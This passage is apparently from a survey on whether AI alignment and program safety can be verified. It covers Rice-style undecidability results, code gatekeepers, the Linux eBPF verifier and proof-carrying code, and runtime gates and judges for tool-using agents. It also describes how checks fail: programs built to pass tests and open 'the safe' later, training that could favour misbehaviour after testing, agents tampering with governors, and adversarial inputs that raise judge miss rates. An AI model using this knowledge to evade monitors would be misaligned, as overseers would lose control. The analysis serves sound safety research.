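In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) derive a design method from the calculator argument. They accept that no program can decide for every AI model whether its outputs will always be acceptable. They therefore propose that developers start with a finite set of components and ways of combining them, and prove that each component has the desired property and that each way of combining them preserves it. Every system built from this set then has the property too, and the number of such systems is unlimited.

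Melo and colleagues' main example is the property of always halting. A layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations, so any finite stack of layers always finishes. Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces a special end marker. It may never produce one, so developers cap the number of pieces. An agent that calls the model again after every action adds a second loop around the first. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit on the order of 2^80 steps and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

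A judge function determines whether an output is acceptable. It is a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false". If a model is certain to halt, developers can add a filter that runs the judge on each output. The filter releases the output if the judge returns "true" and otherwise substitutes a standard output that the judge is known to accept. Every output of the combined system therefore passes the judge, whatever model is inside. The filter requires extra computation and reduces accuracy somewhat when the standard output replaces a useful one.

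The published version has the bolder title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). The preprint claims, more carefully, that a guaranteed halt makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. Even this claim is too strong if the inputs can be of any length. The program that adds correctly only if M never halts will itself always halt, because it simulates M for only *a* steps, but its correctness is still undecidable. The question is decidable in the neural-network example because the inputs also have a fixed length. With L bits of input there are 2^L cases, and a checker can in principle try them all. For an agent with finitely many possible perceptions, a counter with a fixed limit has the same effect as scrapping the office robot after 100 cycles.

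The filter avoids this search, but its guarantee depends on the quality of the judge. Melo and colleagues assume that a judge that captures what people want already exists, but creating one is the problem of validation. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also approve a series of steps that ends badly. Suppose it approves each small increase in a vehicle's speed because nothing is in the way yet. When a wall comes into view, braking and not braking may both lead to a crash, and the filter has no acceptable output left to substitute. To prevent this, the judge must reject actions that would later leave the agent without an acceptable option, as Jilk's condition of viability requires.

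Gumbau Mezquita argued, partly in reply to this proposal, that no procedure can verify all finite systems. The filter works without such a procedure, so the argument doesn't refute it.

### Properties that depend on speed

Fox raises a technical objection to this use of Rice's theorem. The theorem covers only properties of the function that a machine computes, and many traits people care about also depend on how the machine computes it. Fox gives intelligence as an example. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, however good the answers were.

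This counts against a secondary claim in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper, that Rice's theorem rules out any procedure for recognizing superintelligence, so people might not know when it had arrived. It does not affect their main theorem, because the proof does not use Rice's theorem and Fox agrees that harm as they define it depends only on the outputs and is undecidable.

Fox doubts, however, that their definition captures containment. A machine might write a secret in its memory, where anyone watching could read it, and then erase it before giving a harmless output. Morality may also involve speed. In Fox's example, a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. Fox argues that a machine that thinks for too long in nearly every such case is not moral, even if it would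 eventually have chosen well.

Fox shows that Rice's theorem cannot prove a trait undecidable if the trait fails the theorem's condition, but acknowledges that such a trait may still be undecidable. For example, the trait "never presses the red button and has an even number of lines" depends on a program's text, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. But adding a blank line makes an odd number of lines even without changing behaviour, so a checker for this trait could be used to decide whether any program obeys the red-button rule. The direct method of proof also works for leaks if M can be simulated without leaking anything, because a program can run that simulation and write the secret into its memory if M halts.

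Jilk's formalism meets Rice's condition because whether an agent obeys depends only on its policy. The histories do not record how long the program took to choose an action, so the model cannot express a rule such as "brake within a tenth of a second" unless a late response counts as waiting. Two programs that compute the same function at different speeds can then behave differently, and Rice's theorem no longer applies directly.

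### A version of Rice's theorem for robots

In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) prove a theorem for agents with deadlines. Their robots never halt. In every cycle, a robot must read its sensors and act within a fixed amount of computation. If its program doesn't finish in time, the robot idles for that cycle. A robot's behaviour is the set of all endless streams of perceptions and actions it can produce, and the robot satisfies a property if all its streams do.

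The theorem covers properties that some robots have and others lack, provided that they meet two further conditions:

- If a stream violates the property, putting a finite period of idling in front of it does not cure the violation.
- If a stream of pure idling violates the property, putting any finite activity in front of it does not cure the violation.

The red-button rule meets both conditions. The rule "press green in the first cycle" fails the condition on idling streams, because a robot that presses green and then idles forever still complies. This rule is decidable for these robots, since a checker can run the program for one cycle on every possible first perception. The example shows why the theorem needs its extra conditions and how a deadline can make some questions about behaviour decidable.

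For the properties it covers, the proof extends the example of the robot that simulates M and presses the red button if M halts. If idling satisfies the property, the robot idles during the simulation and, if M halts, starts to behave like a robot that violates the property. If idling violates the property, the robot behaves like one that satisfies it during the simulation and, if M halts, goes idle for good. Robots too simple to simulate M may get the result from an outside computer. A checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

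Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that reads the robot's program, tests the robot for a finite time, and then says yes or no. They allow it any powers, including the ability to solve the halting problem. No such verifier is always right if the robot can find out the verdict, because one can build a robot that misbehaves after a "yes" and behaves well after a "no". The proof depends on this access to the verdict. It also treats rejecting a robot that then behaves well as the same kind of error as approving one that then misbehaves, though few people would want the verifier to approve this robot.

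They conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components that keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs. This goes too far, since a governor that blocks individual actions does not have to classify whole programs. They also conclude that designers should use methods that make systems correct by construction, which agrees with CSER and with Melo and colleagues. Their theorem therefore strengthens the case against checking arbitrary robots after the fact, but gives no reason to think that well-designed ones cannot be verified.

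### Whether a certified system can be general

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the much broader claim that nobody can fully control advanced AI and that the best one can hope for is "Safer AI". Yampolskiy deliberately concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code. Gumbau Mezquita credits Yampolskiy with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents.

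Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. The theorems of Rice, Jilk, and Alfonseca and colleagues show only that every checker fails on some program, but Yampolskiy's claim requires every checker to fail on every sufficiently advanced program. Yampolskiy also holds that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and one can share it without believing that verification is impossible.

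Gumbau Mezquita tries to close this gap by arguing that any system general enough to count as artificial general intelligence cannot be given a lasting certification, and that handing the task to a second AI doesn't help. On this argument, a supervisor able to audit such a system would have to be just as expressive, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. The theorem behind this regress assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a supervisor can be a fixed program. It can also be much simpler than the agent it supervises if the agent has to supply a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Gumbau Mezquita objects that under this arrangement the agent could not perform safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That would make the agent less useful, but it wouldn't mean that the supervisor needs a supervisor of its own.

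A related theorem in the paper states that any verifier that observes behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and approves whenever it sees nothing wrong, will approve some sequence of unsafe systems at every stage. The systems in the proof behave well on the inputs the verifier will examine and badly on all others. The theorem is a sound warning about testing, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the program and proves something about all inputs.

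The argument concludes that a system with lasting certification must have stopped changing the function it computes, and so is "by definition" no longer general. But a system can keep changing that function and stay certified if its updates cannot affect the certified property, as with the robot's mechanical guard. Gumbau Mezquita allows for this exception when discussing systems restricted to a small set of permitted changes, and replies that such systems give up some capacity for self-improvement.

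The second half depends on what "general" means, and the paper uses the word in two ways. It first defines a general system as one that can represent arithmetic and every computable function. A program that runs any program it is given satisfies this definition, even though the function it computes never changes. The later step requires a general system to keep rewriting itself without restriction. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this second definition, but the definition excludes systems that most people would call general. In Hutter's model, a policy takes the whole history into account, so an agent can learn a language or a trade from experience while its program and policy stay the same. Gumbau Mezquita has not proved that certifying such an agent would make it less general.

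## A gatekeeper that reads an agent's programs before they run

AI assistants often write and run small programs as part of their work, so developers need a way to decide which ones may run. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that makes this decision from the code alone. The rules are fixed, and the gatekeeper has no limit on its computing time. It also has the full text of each program, so missing information can't explain any failure.

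### Three requirements and the evidence for them

Pérez-Acle considers three requirements, each on its own:

- Safety: the program never performs a forbidden operation, such as opening the safe.
- Confidentiality: the program receives one of two secret memos and publishes a report, which must read the same whichever memo it received.
- Response: every customer eventually gets a valid answer. There is no deadline, and the quality of the answer doesn't matter.

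The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict requires a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a procedure can check in finite time. If a program opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that many steps and check whether the safe opens. The gatekeeper can search for a certificate by trying all possible ones in turn. A sound and complete rulebook of this kind therefore exists exactly when the property is confirmable.

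For safety, the gatekeeper can confirm violations but not compliance, as with the red-button rule. For confidentiality and response, it can confirm neither. The proofs again use programs whose behaviour depends on whether a machine M halts.

A program that simulates M and publishes the memo if M halts keeps the secret exactly when M never halts. A complete rulebook for programs that keep secrets would therefore confirm non-halting for every M that never halts, which is impossible. To show that leaks cannot be confirmed either, Pérez-Acle uses a program that publishes "0" at once if it receives memo A. If it receives memo B, it simulates M and publishes "0" only if M halts. Both reports read "0" if M halts. Otherwise the report for memo B stays empty forever, which counts as a leak, so a certificate of the leak would show that M never halts.

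A similar argument applies to the response requirement. One program answers customer number n unless M halts within n steps, in which case the program hangs, so it answers every customer exactly when M never halts. Another program simulates M for every customer and answers only if M halts, so it breaks the requirement exactly when M never halts.

The result for confidentiality depends on what an observer can see. In Pérez-Acle's definition, the observer sees the published values in order but has no clock and cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is still running. With a clock, the observer could compare the two runs step by step, and any leak would show at some step. Violations could then be confirmed, as safety violations can.

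Pérez-Acle also proves that compliance with any requirement that concerns only visible behaviour can be confirmed exactly when a finite record can establish it and nothing the program does later can undo it. "The program writes to the audit log before it changes any file" is such a requirement, because a log entry with no earlier file change permanently establishes compliance. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to use this form where they can. However, no requirement of this form can exclude later harm, since a program may do anything after it has complied, in this case by writing to the log.

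### A program that depends on an open problem

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

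Computers have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so testing is of little use here. Pérez-Acle ran the program for different lengths of time, from 10 steps to a million, and it passed every test. At step 1,001, the same test caught a control program that looked for a square number of one million or more.

Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify the Goldbach program unless somebody proves the conjecture. Strictly speaking, a rulebook could list the program as permitted, and that rulebook would be sound if the conjecture is true. But without a proof, nobody would know it was sound or have reason to rely on it.

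According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A gatekeeper could now admit the program if it searched for a counterexample to this weaker statement instead.

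Goldbach's conjecture remains open. *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* (2026) assumes a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, to show that there are at most roughly √N exceptions up to N, but a single exception would open the safe. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) derives results about Goldbach's conjecture, but it assumes the Riemann hypothesis and further hypotheses.

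### What a rulebook leaves out

A longer rulebook can cover more programs, but every sound rulebook for safe programs omits some of them. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct an omitted program q from the rulebook's own verifier, the procedure that checks certificates:

1. q contains a copy of the verifier and uses it to search for a certificate that q is safe. (A program can refer to its own text by a standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem.)
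2. If q finds a certificate, it opens the safe. Otherwise it keeps searching.
3. Suppose a certificate exists. Then q finds it and opens the safe, so the rulebook has certified an unsafe program, which a sound rulebook never does.
4. Therefore no certificate exists, q searches forever, and the safe stays shut. q is safe, but the rulebook does not cover it.

The program q consists of the verifier and a fixed amount of extra code, so if the verifier is n bits long, q is n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound checkers, including one that approves any program whose text does not contain the forbidden operation. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra code was under 950 characters each time. No checker approved the q built for it, and no q opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

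Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can see from the argument that q is safe. They could add q to the rulebook as a special case, but the same construction would then produce another safe program that the new rulebook omits. Every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. The argument doesn't show what share of safe programs a rulebook omits, or whether anyone would want to run the omitted ones.

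Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gatekeeper tossed coins and, for each program, gave the right verdict with a probability of at least two thirds. A deterministic procedure could simulate the gatekeeper on all possible sequences of coin tosses, making the sequences longer until one verdict had a probability of more than half. That verdict would be correct, so the procedure would decide an undecidable question.

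*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) makes a similar claim about single decisions by an AI system, but its proof does not support the claim. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the AI system's output and the policy as one string x. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system and every large enough n, there is no x for which the formal system can prove "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

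The proof uses a short program that searches the system's proofs for the first statement of this form and prints the x in that statement. This program consists of a fixed part and the digits of n, so it is much shorter than n bits when n is large. But then x has a complexity below n, which contradicts the statement.

The theorem is about proving compliance and high complexity together, so it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. Proving high complexity is the hard part, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, and a verifier does not need to do it. If the policy is that every reply must begin with a greeting, a checker that reads the first line can certify every compliant reply, however complex the rest is.

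Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This can be good advice, but it would not avoid the supposed limit. A fixed checker would still have to accept the proof, so if Hasan's conclusion were true, some compliant outputs would have no acceptable proof. Pérez-Acle's result does not have this problem, since q lacks a certificate for safety alone.

### Finite computers

One objection is that real computers are finite and real programs run under time limits. As with the office robot scrapped after 100 cycles, a gatekeeper can run each program for its whole budget of T steps. It can then tell whether the program meets all three requirements, if the response requirement covers a limited number of customers.

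Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than this on every program. For any checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Like the robot built to contradict predictions about itself, this program makes any verdict wrong if it has time to react. An always-correct checker must therefore take about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor that depends on the checker, so that the program's budget runs out before it can react. The program can be short because it only has to store the number T, and a budget of a trillion steps takes 40 bits to write down.

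To demonstrate this, Pérez-Acle wrote such programs against eight checkers, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole budget was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the budget and one that searched the text for the forbidden operation. The half-budget checker gave its verdict after T/2 + 1 steps, and the program opened the safe two steps later.

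A quick check of the code therefore cannot replace a full trial run in a sandbox (a sealed environment where the program can do no damage) unless the office accepts that the check will sometimes be wrong or inconclusive. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a quick check may still give a correct verdict on most programs.

For a program with m bits of memory and no outside input, a trial run of 2^m steps settles whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle infers that an always-correct checker would need on the order of 2^m steps for some program. This inference has a gap when programs are limited to m bits. The program that forces the checker to take that long has to run the checker inside itself, which may require more than m bits. If it does, a checker that only judges m-bit programs does not have to handle it.

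Pérez-Acle's argument establishes a limit on the checker's memory. An always-correct checker for programs that use m bits of memory must use about m bits or more, because otherwise one of those programs could contain the checker and make its answer wrong. To show that every such checker must also be slow, one would have to prove that P, the class of problems computers can solve in a reasonable time, differs from PSPACE, the class they can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The argument does not prove this.

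The language model inside an AI agent is finite too. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and the model can read 200,000 of them at once, there are 100,000^200,000, or 10^1,000,000, possible full-length inputs. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Testing every input would show whether any of them makes the model produce a forbidden output, but nobody can test more than a tiny fraction. A proof could still cover every input at once, as it can for a calculator.

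### Random programs and hostile ones

The programs in these proofs are designed to defeat a gatekeeper. To find out how often other programs cause problems for one, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. An instruction could change or compare numbers, jump to another part of the program, publish a value, open the safe, or stop. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe was still shut.

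Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. With 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. With 16 steps it missed at most 2.9% at any program length, and with 32 steps at most 0.2%. With 64 steps it missed two programs in total, and with 128 or more it missed none. At every length, half of the unsafe programs opened the safe within about six steps, and the slowest took 123.

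A random program rarely opens the safe late, because that usually requires a loop that ends at the right moment. A person can write such a loop in a few instructions. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a number d and opens the safe at step 2d + 3. With d set to a million, it passes any test that runs for two million steps. Pérez-Acle therefore calls the obstruction adversarial rather than typical.

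The figures are less reassuring about real assistants. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true status the software could not determine, so a program that opened the safe very late could have been excluded instead of counted as a miss. The programs people ask assistants to write are also not random, and many act late for ordinary reasons. A script that deletes old backups after thirty days does nothing suspicious in a ten-minute test. If developers reward an assistant whenever the gatekeeper admits its programs, training could unintentionally favour programs that misbehave only after the test ends.

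Longer tests also do not remove one kind of confidentiality error. With 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected 0.03% to 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, and the share did not fall even at 4,096 steps. In the cases that Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless sequence for both memos, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one report was longer than the other, and this difference looked like a leak.

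### Lists that are good enough

An office can decide which compliant programs a gatekeeper must admit and leave it free to admit or refuse the other compliant ones. The gatekeeper then needs a set of programs that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some such set is decidable. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough.

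Suppose the office needs its assistant only to add up spreadsheet columns. It could require the assistant to write programs in a small language that has no command for opening the safe and whose loops run once over each row and then stop. The gatekeeper admits a program if it is written in this language and rejects it otherwise. Every program it admits eventually finishes and cannot open the safe, but it also rejects countless harmless programs written in other languages.

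The method fails if the office requires the gatekeeper to admit every safe program, because the set of all safe programs is not even confirmable. Requiring it to admit only the urgent safe programs does not help if staff can mark any safe program as urgent, because the gatekeeper must still be able to recognize every safe program.

Simple lists can also exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on machines with few states. A list that admitted only machines without the forbidden operation covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, the coverage of a list that admitted only machines that publish nothing fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. The machines were small enough for software to classify them all exactly, so the losses came from the crude lists and not from undecidability.

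### The Linux verifier and programs that carry proofs

Linux already uses a gatekeeper of this kind. Its eBPF technology lets people run their own small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A bad program could corrupt the kernel's memory or never finish, so a verifier examines each program before it runs.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier works in two stages. It first checks the program's structure, rejecting loops and instructions that can never run. It then follows every possible path, simulating each instruction and recording what kind of value each register (a small storage slot) holds. Developers have since relaxed the ban on loops. According to LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, the verifier now has special support for many kinds of loop but still goes through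 simple ones iteration by iteration. It can therefore reach its limit of one million instructions and reject a program that a better analysis would accept.

False rejections also occur in programs without loops. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, gives an example of a program that takes a number, either 0 or −1, and clears some of its bits, leaving either 0 or −134. The program would read a register it has not initialized only if the result were −136, which never happens. The verifier records which bits of the result might be set, but not that they are always set together. It therefore treats −136 as possible and rejects the program.

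Sun proposed changing the kernel so that when the verifier gets stuck, it sends the condition it needs to a solver outside the kernel, which tries to prove it. In the example, the solver produced a 715-step proof that the program can never reach the bad instruction. The kernel then checked the proof and continued. Such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, but they don't have to be trusted, because a faulty proof fails the check. The checker has about 5,000 lines.

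With this change, the verifier could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and even the largest took under about three seconds to check. Sun later explained that the collection originally had 1,588 compiled files, many of them versions of the same source program, and that 512 remained after removing those that led to the same analysis by the verifier. Because the collection consists of rejected programs, the results do not show how often the verifier rejects safe programs in everyday use.

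Computer scientists call the general method proof-carrying code, since the program arrives with a proof that the gatekeeper can check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes using it for the whole analysis, not only where the existing verifier gets stuck. For a loop that reads a network packet, the certificate might state that the current position never passes the end of the packet. The checker confirms that this is true when the loop begins, that each pass keeps it true, and that it makes every memory access safe. This way, the checker doesn't need to go through the loop iteration by iteration. Fink's prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, takes a related approach in which programmers annotate their code to help with the proof, and a small checker examines the compiled result.

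Proof-carrying code moves the work of finding a proof to whoever wants to run the program. That work can be enormous. For example, certifying a program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would require a proof of the hypothesis. Such a program can be written because the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a computer can test one number at a time. Nobody could have supplied the certificate until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, released a proof that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). A gatekeeper that accepts Lean proofs could now admit the program, since checking the proof requires no understanding of number theory, but it would still have to refuse the Goldbach program.

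A gatekeeper's guarantee depends on both the checker and the policy it enforces. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that between versions 6.3 and 6.13 of the kernel, developers made at least 73 bug fixes that changed only the verifier's main file. Some verifier bugs can let a harmful program through, which makes the verifier unsound. Fink argues that a smaller checker would be easier to audit. Someone would still have to decide what a safe program may do. The policy has to cover every kernel function that a program can call. It also has to be kept up to date as the kernel changes, which Fink describes as a central design problem.

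## Gates that check each action of a tool-using agent

A gate only has to check an agent's next action, whereas a gatekeeper has to predict everything a program might do. Jilk calls such a gate a "deontological governor". It receives the agent's history and proposed next action, and passes the action on only if the rules allow it. Otherwise, it substitutes an allowed action, which it can find by checking every possible action in turn.

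For the robot that simulates a machine M and presses the red button if M halts, a gate can pass every "wait" and replace any "press red" with "wait" before it reaches the motors. The gate doesn't have to predict whether M will halt. The robot and gate together obey the rule whatever M does, and a short proof about the gate shows this. The proof still holds after engineers rewrite the robot's software or the robot learns something new, because it doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its actions. Jilk's theorem does not apply to agents fitted with this gate, because all of them obey and the correct verdict is always "yes".

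### What a governor needs

Jilk compares the device to the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for armed military robots in the late 2000s. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's control software and its motors and weapons, and it checks every lethal action before the robot carries it out. Its rules are logical formulas. Some are prohibitions from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and others are obligations from the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. In the prototype, which ran in a simulator, one prohibition applied whenever the robot had identified a target near a cultural landmark. When the governor suppresses an action, the robot continues its mission, and its planning software or a human commander is notified of the rule that blocked the action.

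Such formulas are easy to evaluate, but their inputs come from the robot's perception. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a robot would eventually be able to tell legitimate targets from others and report how certain it was. If the robot mistakes a museum for a warehouse, the governor will apply the landmark rule correctly to a false description and may let the robot fire.

The rules of Jilk's governor also depend on what its inputs and outputs mean. For the office robot, they must specify which motor commands press the red button, so a new arm or camera means revising them. Jilk expects this to be much less work than writing a new proof for every version of the agent. The rules must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor, and Jilk warns that tampering may be hard to define with a decidable rule.

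The rules have to be decidable because the gate must always either allow or block an action. This excludes the rule "never install a program that would ever press the red button". The office could instead require every program the robot installs to run behind a copy of the same gate. Jilk objects that a successor would then need the same inputs and outputs as the original robot, with the same meanings. It is also unclear whether a procedure can always recognise a correct installation of the gate.

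### Policies a gate can enforce exactly

Computer security researchers had studied a similar question before Jilk. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. According to Basin and co-authors (2012), the result is that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. A monitor never has grounds to step in to enforce a liveness property, because the record so far never shows a violation.

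Gates also cannot enforce some safety properties. Basin and co-authors distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. For example, a gate that can only block actions cannot make a robot arrive within ten minutes of a bell ringing, because the robot breaks that rule when time runs out, and the gate cannot stop time from passing.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a gate can enforce on a tool-using agent, in which a language model chooses calls to outside software such as email and payment systems. Many of these calls are irreversible. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies:

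- It never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day.
- It sends nothing more once the user has revoked its access.

Ray calls a gate sound if the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the assistant proposes. A gate is transparent if it leaves every action unchanged whenever the whole sequence of proposals complies, which corresponds to completeness in a program checker. Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and some procedure can decide whether any given finite history is still acceptable. The theorem assumes that at least one sequence of actions complies and that the gate has correct answers to any factual questions in the rules. A gate can therefore combine the two properties, which a checker of whole programs cannot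 do under the red-button rule.

One half of the proof constructs the gate. Each time the agent proposes an action, the gate checks whether the history would remain acceptable with that action added, and blocks the action if it wouldn't. The gate is sound because every violation of a safety property happens at some particular action, and transparent because a compliant sequence never contains such an action.

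For the other half, Ray gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which is a liveness property. When the assistant proposes a payment, a transparent gate must let it through, because the confirmation may come next and the whole sequence would then comply. But if the confirmation never comes, the payment has already been made and the policy is broken. The same argument applies to any policy that is not a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions breaks the policy, even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still have been completed acceptably. A transparent gate must allow each action in turn, so it allows the whole sequence.

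An older theoretical model, the edit automaton, can enforce the payment rule by holding back each payment until its confirmation arrives. Ray's gate cannot do this because it must decide on each action when the assistant proposes it. In practice, an office might accept the rule "no payment without a prior confirmation", which is a safety property.

The spending cap and the revocation rule both meet the theorem's conditions. To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and each day. With a cap of $500 and $300 already sent, it blocks a transfer of $250 and allows one of $200. It needs a trustworthy clock to determine when the day ends. To enforce the revocation rule, the gate only has to store whether the user has revoked access.

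Analysing the rules themselves can again be undecidable. A company with hundreds of rules may want to check that each one can block something, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray shows that no procedure can always determine this if the rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. The question is decidable for a narrower language in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a counter has passed the largest number in the rules, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis has finitely many cases. This narrower language can still express the spending cap and the revocation rule.

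### Policies that need a judge

The rule about personal data also forbids particular actions, but no exact procedure can tell whether an email contains personal data. A gate has to rely on a fallible judge, such as a language model that scores each email, and block emails that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations the gate lets through) but increases false blocks (acceptable actions it stops). The information available about an email determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses. Ray points out that combining several judges cannot improve on this limit if they all use the same information, although better information may.

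Small error rates add up over a long task. If a judge misses 1% of violations, independently each time, an agent that attempts 50 violations has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of getting at least one through.

Ray tested 23 judges on short instructions describing 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The instructions came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday work while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. To hold misses to 5%, the calibration method had to set every judge's threshold so strictly that the judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, the judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. The judges saw only the instructions, without the context of a real tool call, so these figures are a rough guide to how well a working gate would do. In a separate test with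 inputs altered to mislead the judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary cases gives no assurance against an attacker.

Another difficulty is that blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Two agents may behave identically without a gate, yet after a block one may stop and the other may propose a new violation. Records of ungated runs cannot tell them apart, so Ray reran an agent with gates in place, 949 times in each condition:

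| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 25.4% | none |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one left the agent almost as useful as it was without the gate, but the fall in successful attacks was small enough to be due to chance. In a further 389 paired runs with the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22.

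### Four gates for an airline's assistant

Many company policies can be checked without a judge because the relevant facts are in a database. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates of this kind on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's policy as text and has tools for changing bookings. The tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. When the agent ran without gates, 78% of its failures left the database in a wrong state and produced no error message.

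Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates as short programs that read the booking database:

- The first blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status make the booking eligible.
- The second blocks baggage changes that remove bags or charge the wrong price.
- The third blocks changes to the number of passengers.
- The fourth blocks changes to a record that the agent has not yet read.

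When a gate blocks a request, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The main experiment ran GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model, five times on each of the 50 tasks. The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. When the experiment was repeated with 15 new runs per task, overall success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. Each check takes only a few database reads and comparisons, with no calls to a language model.

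The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked request with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, but only 2 of 42 by the baggage gate were. A deterministic gate gives the same result every time, even when someone has encoded the policy wrongly. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but the evidence for this is mixed. Removing that gate from a larger set of five lowered success by only 2 percentage points, although removing any of the others raised it.

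The design is also not sound in Ray's sense, because the software lets a request through if a gate crashes. This is meant to avoid false blocks caused by bugs. A company that cared more about preventing violations would have the software block the request instead.

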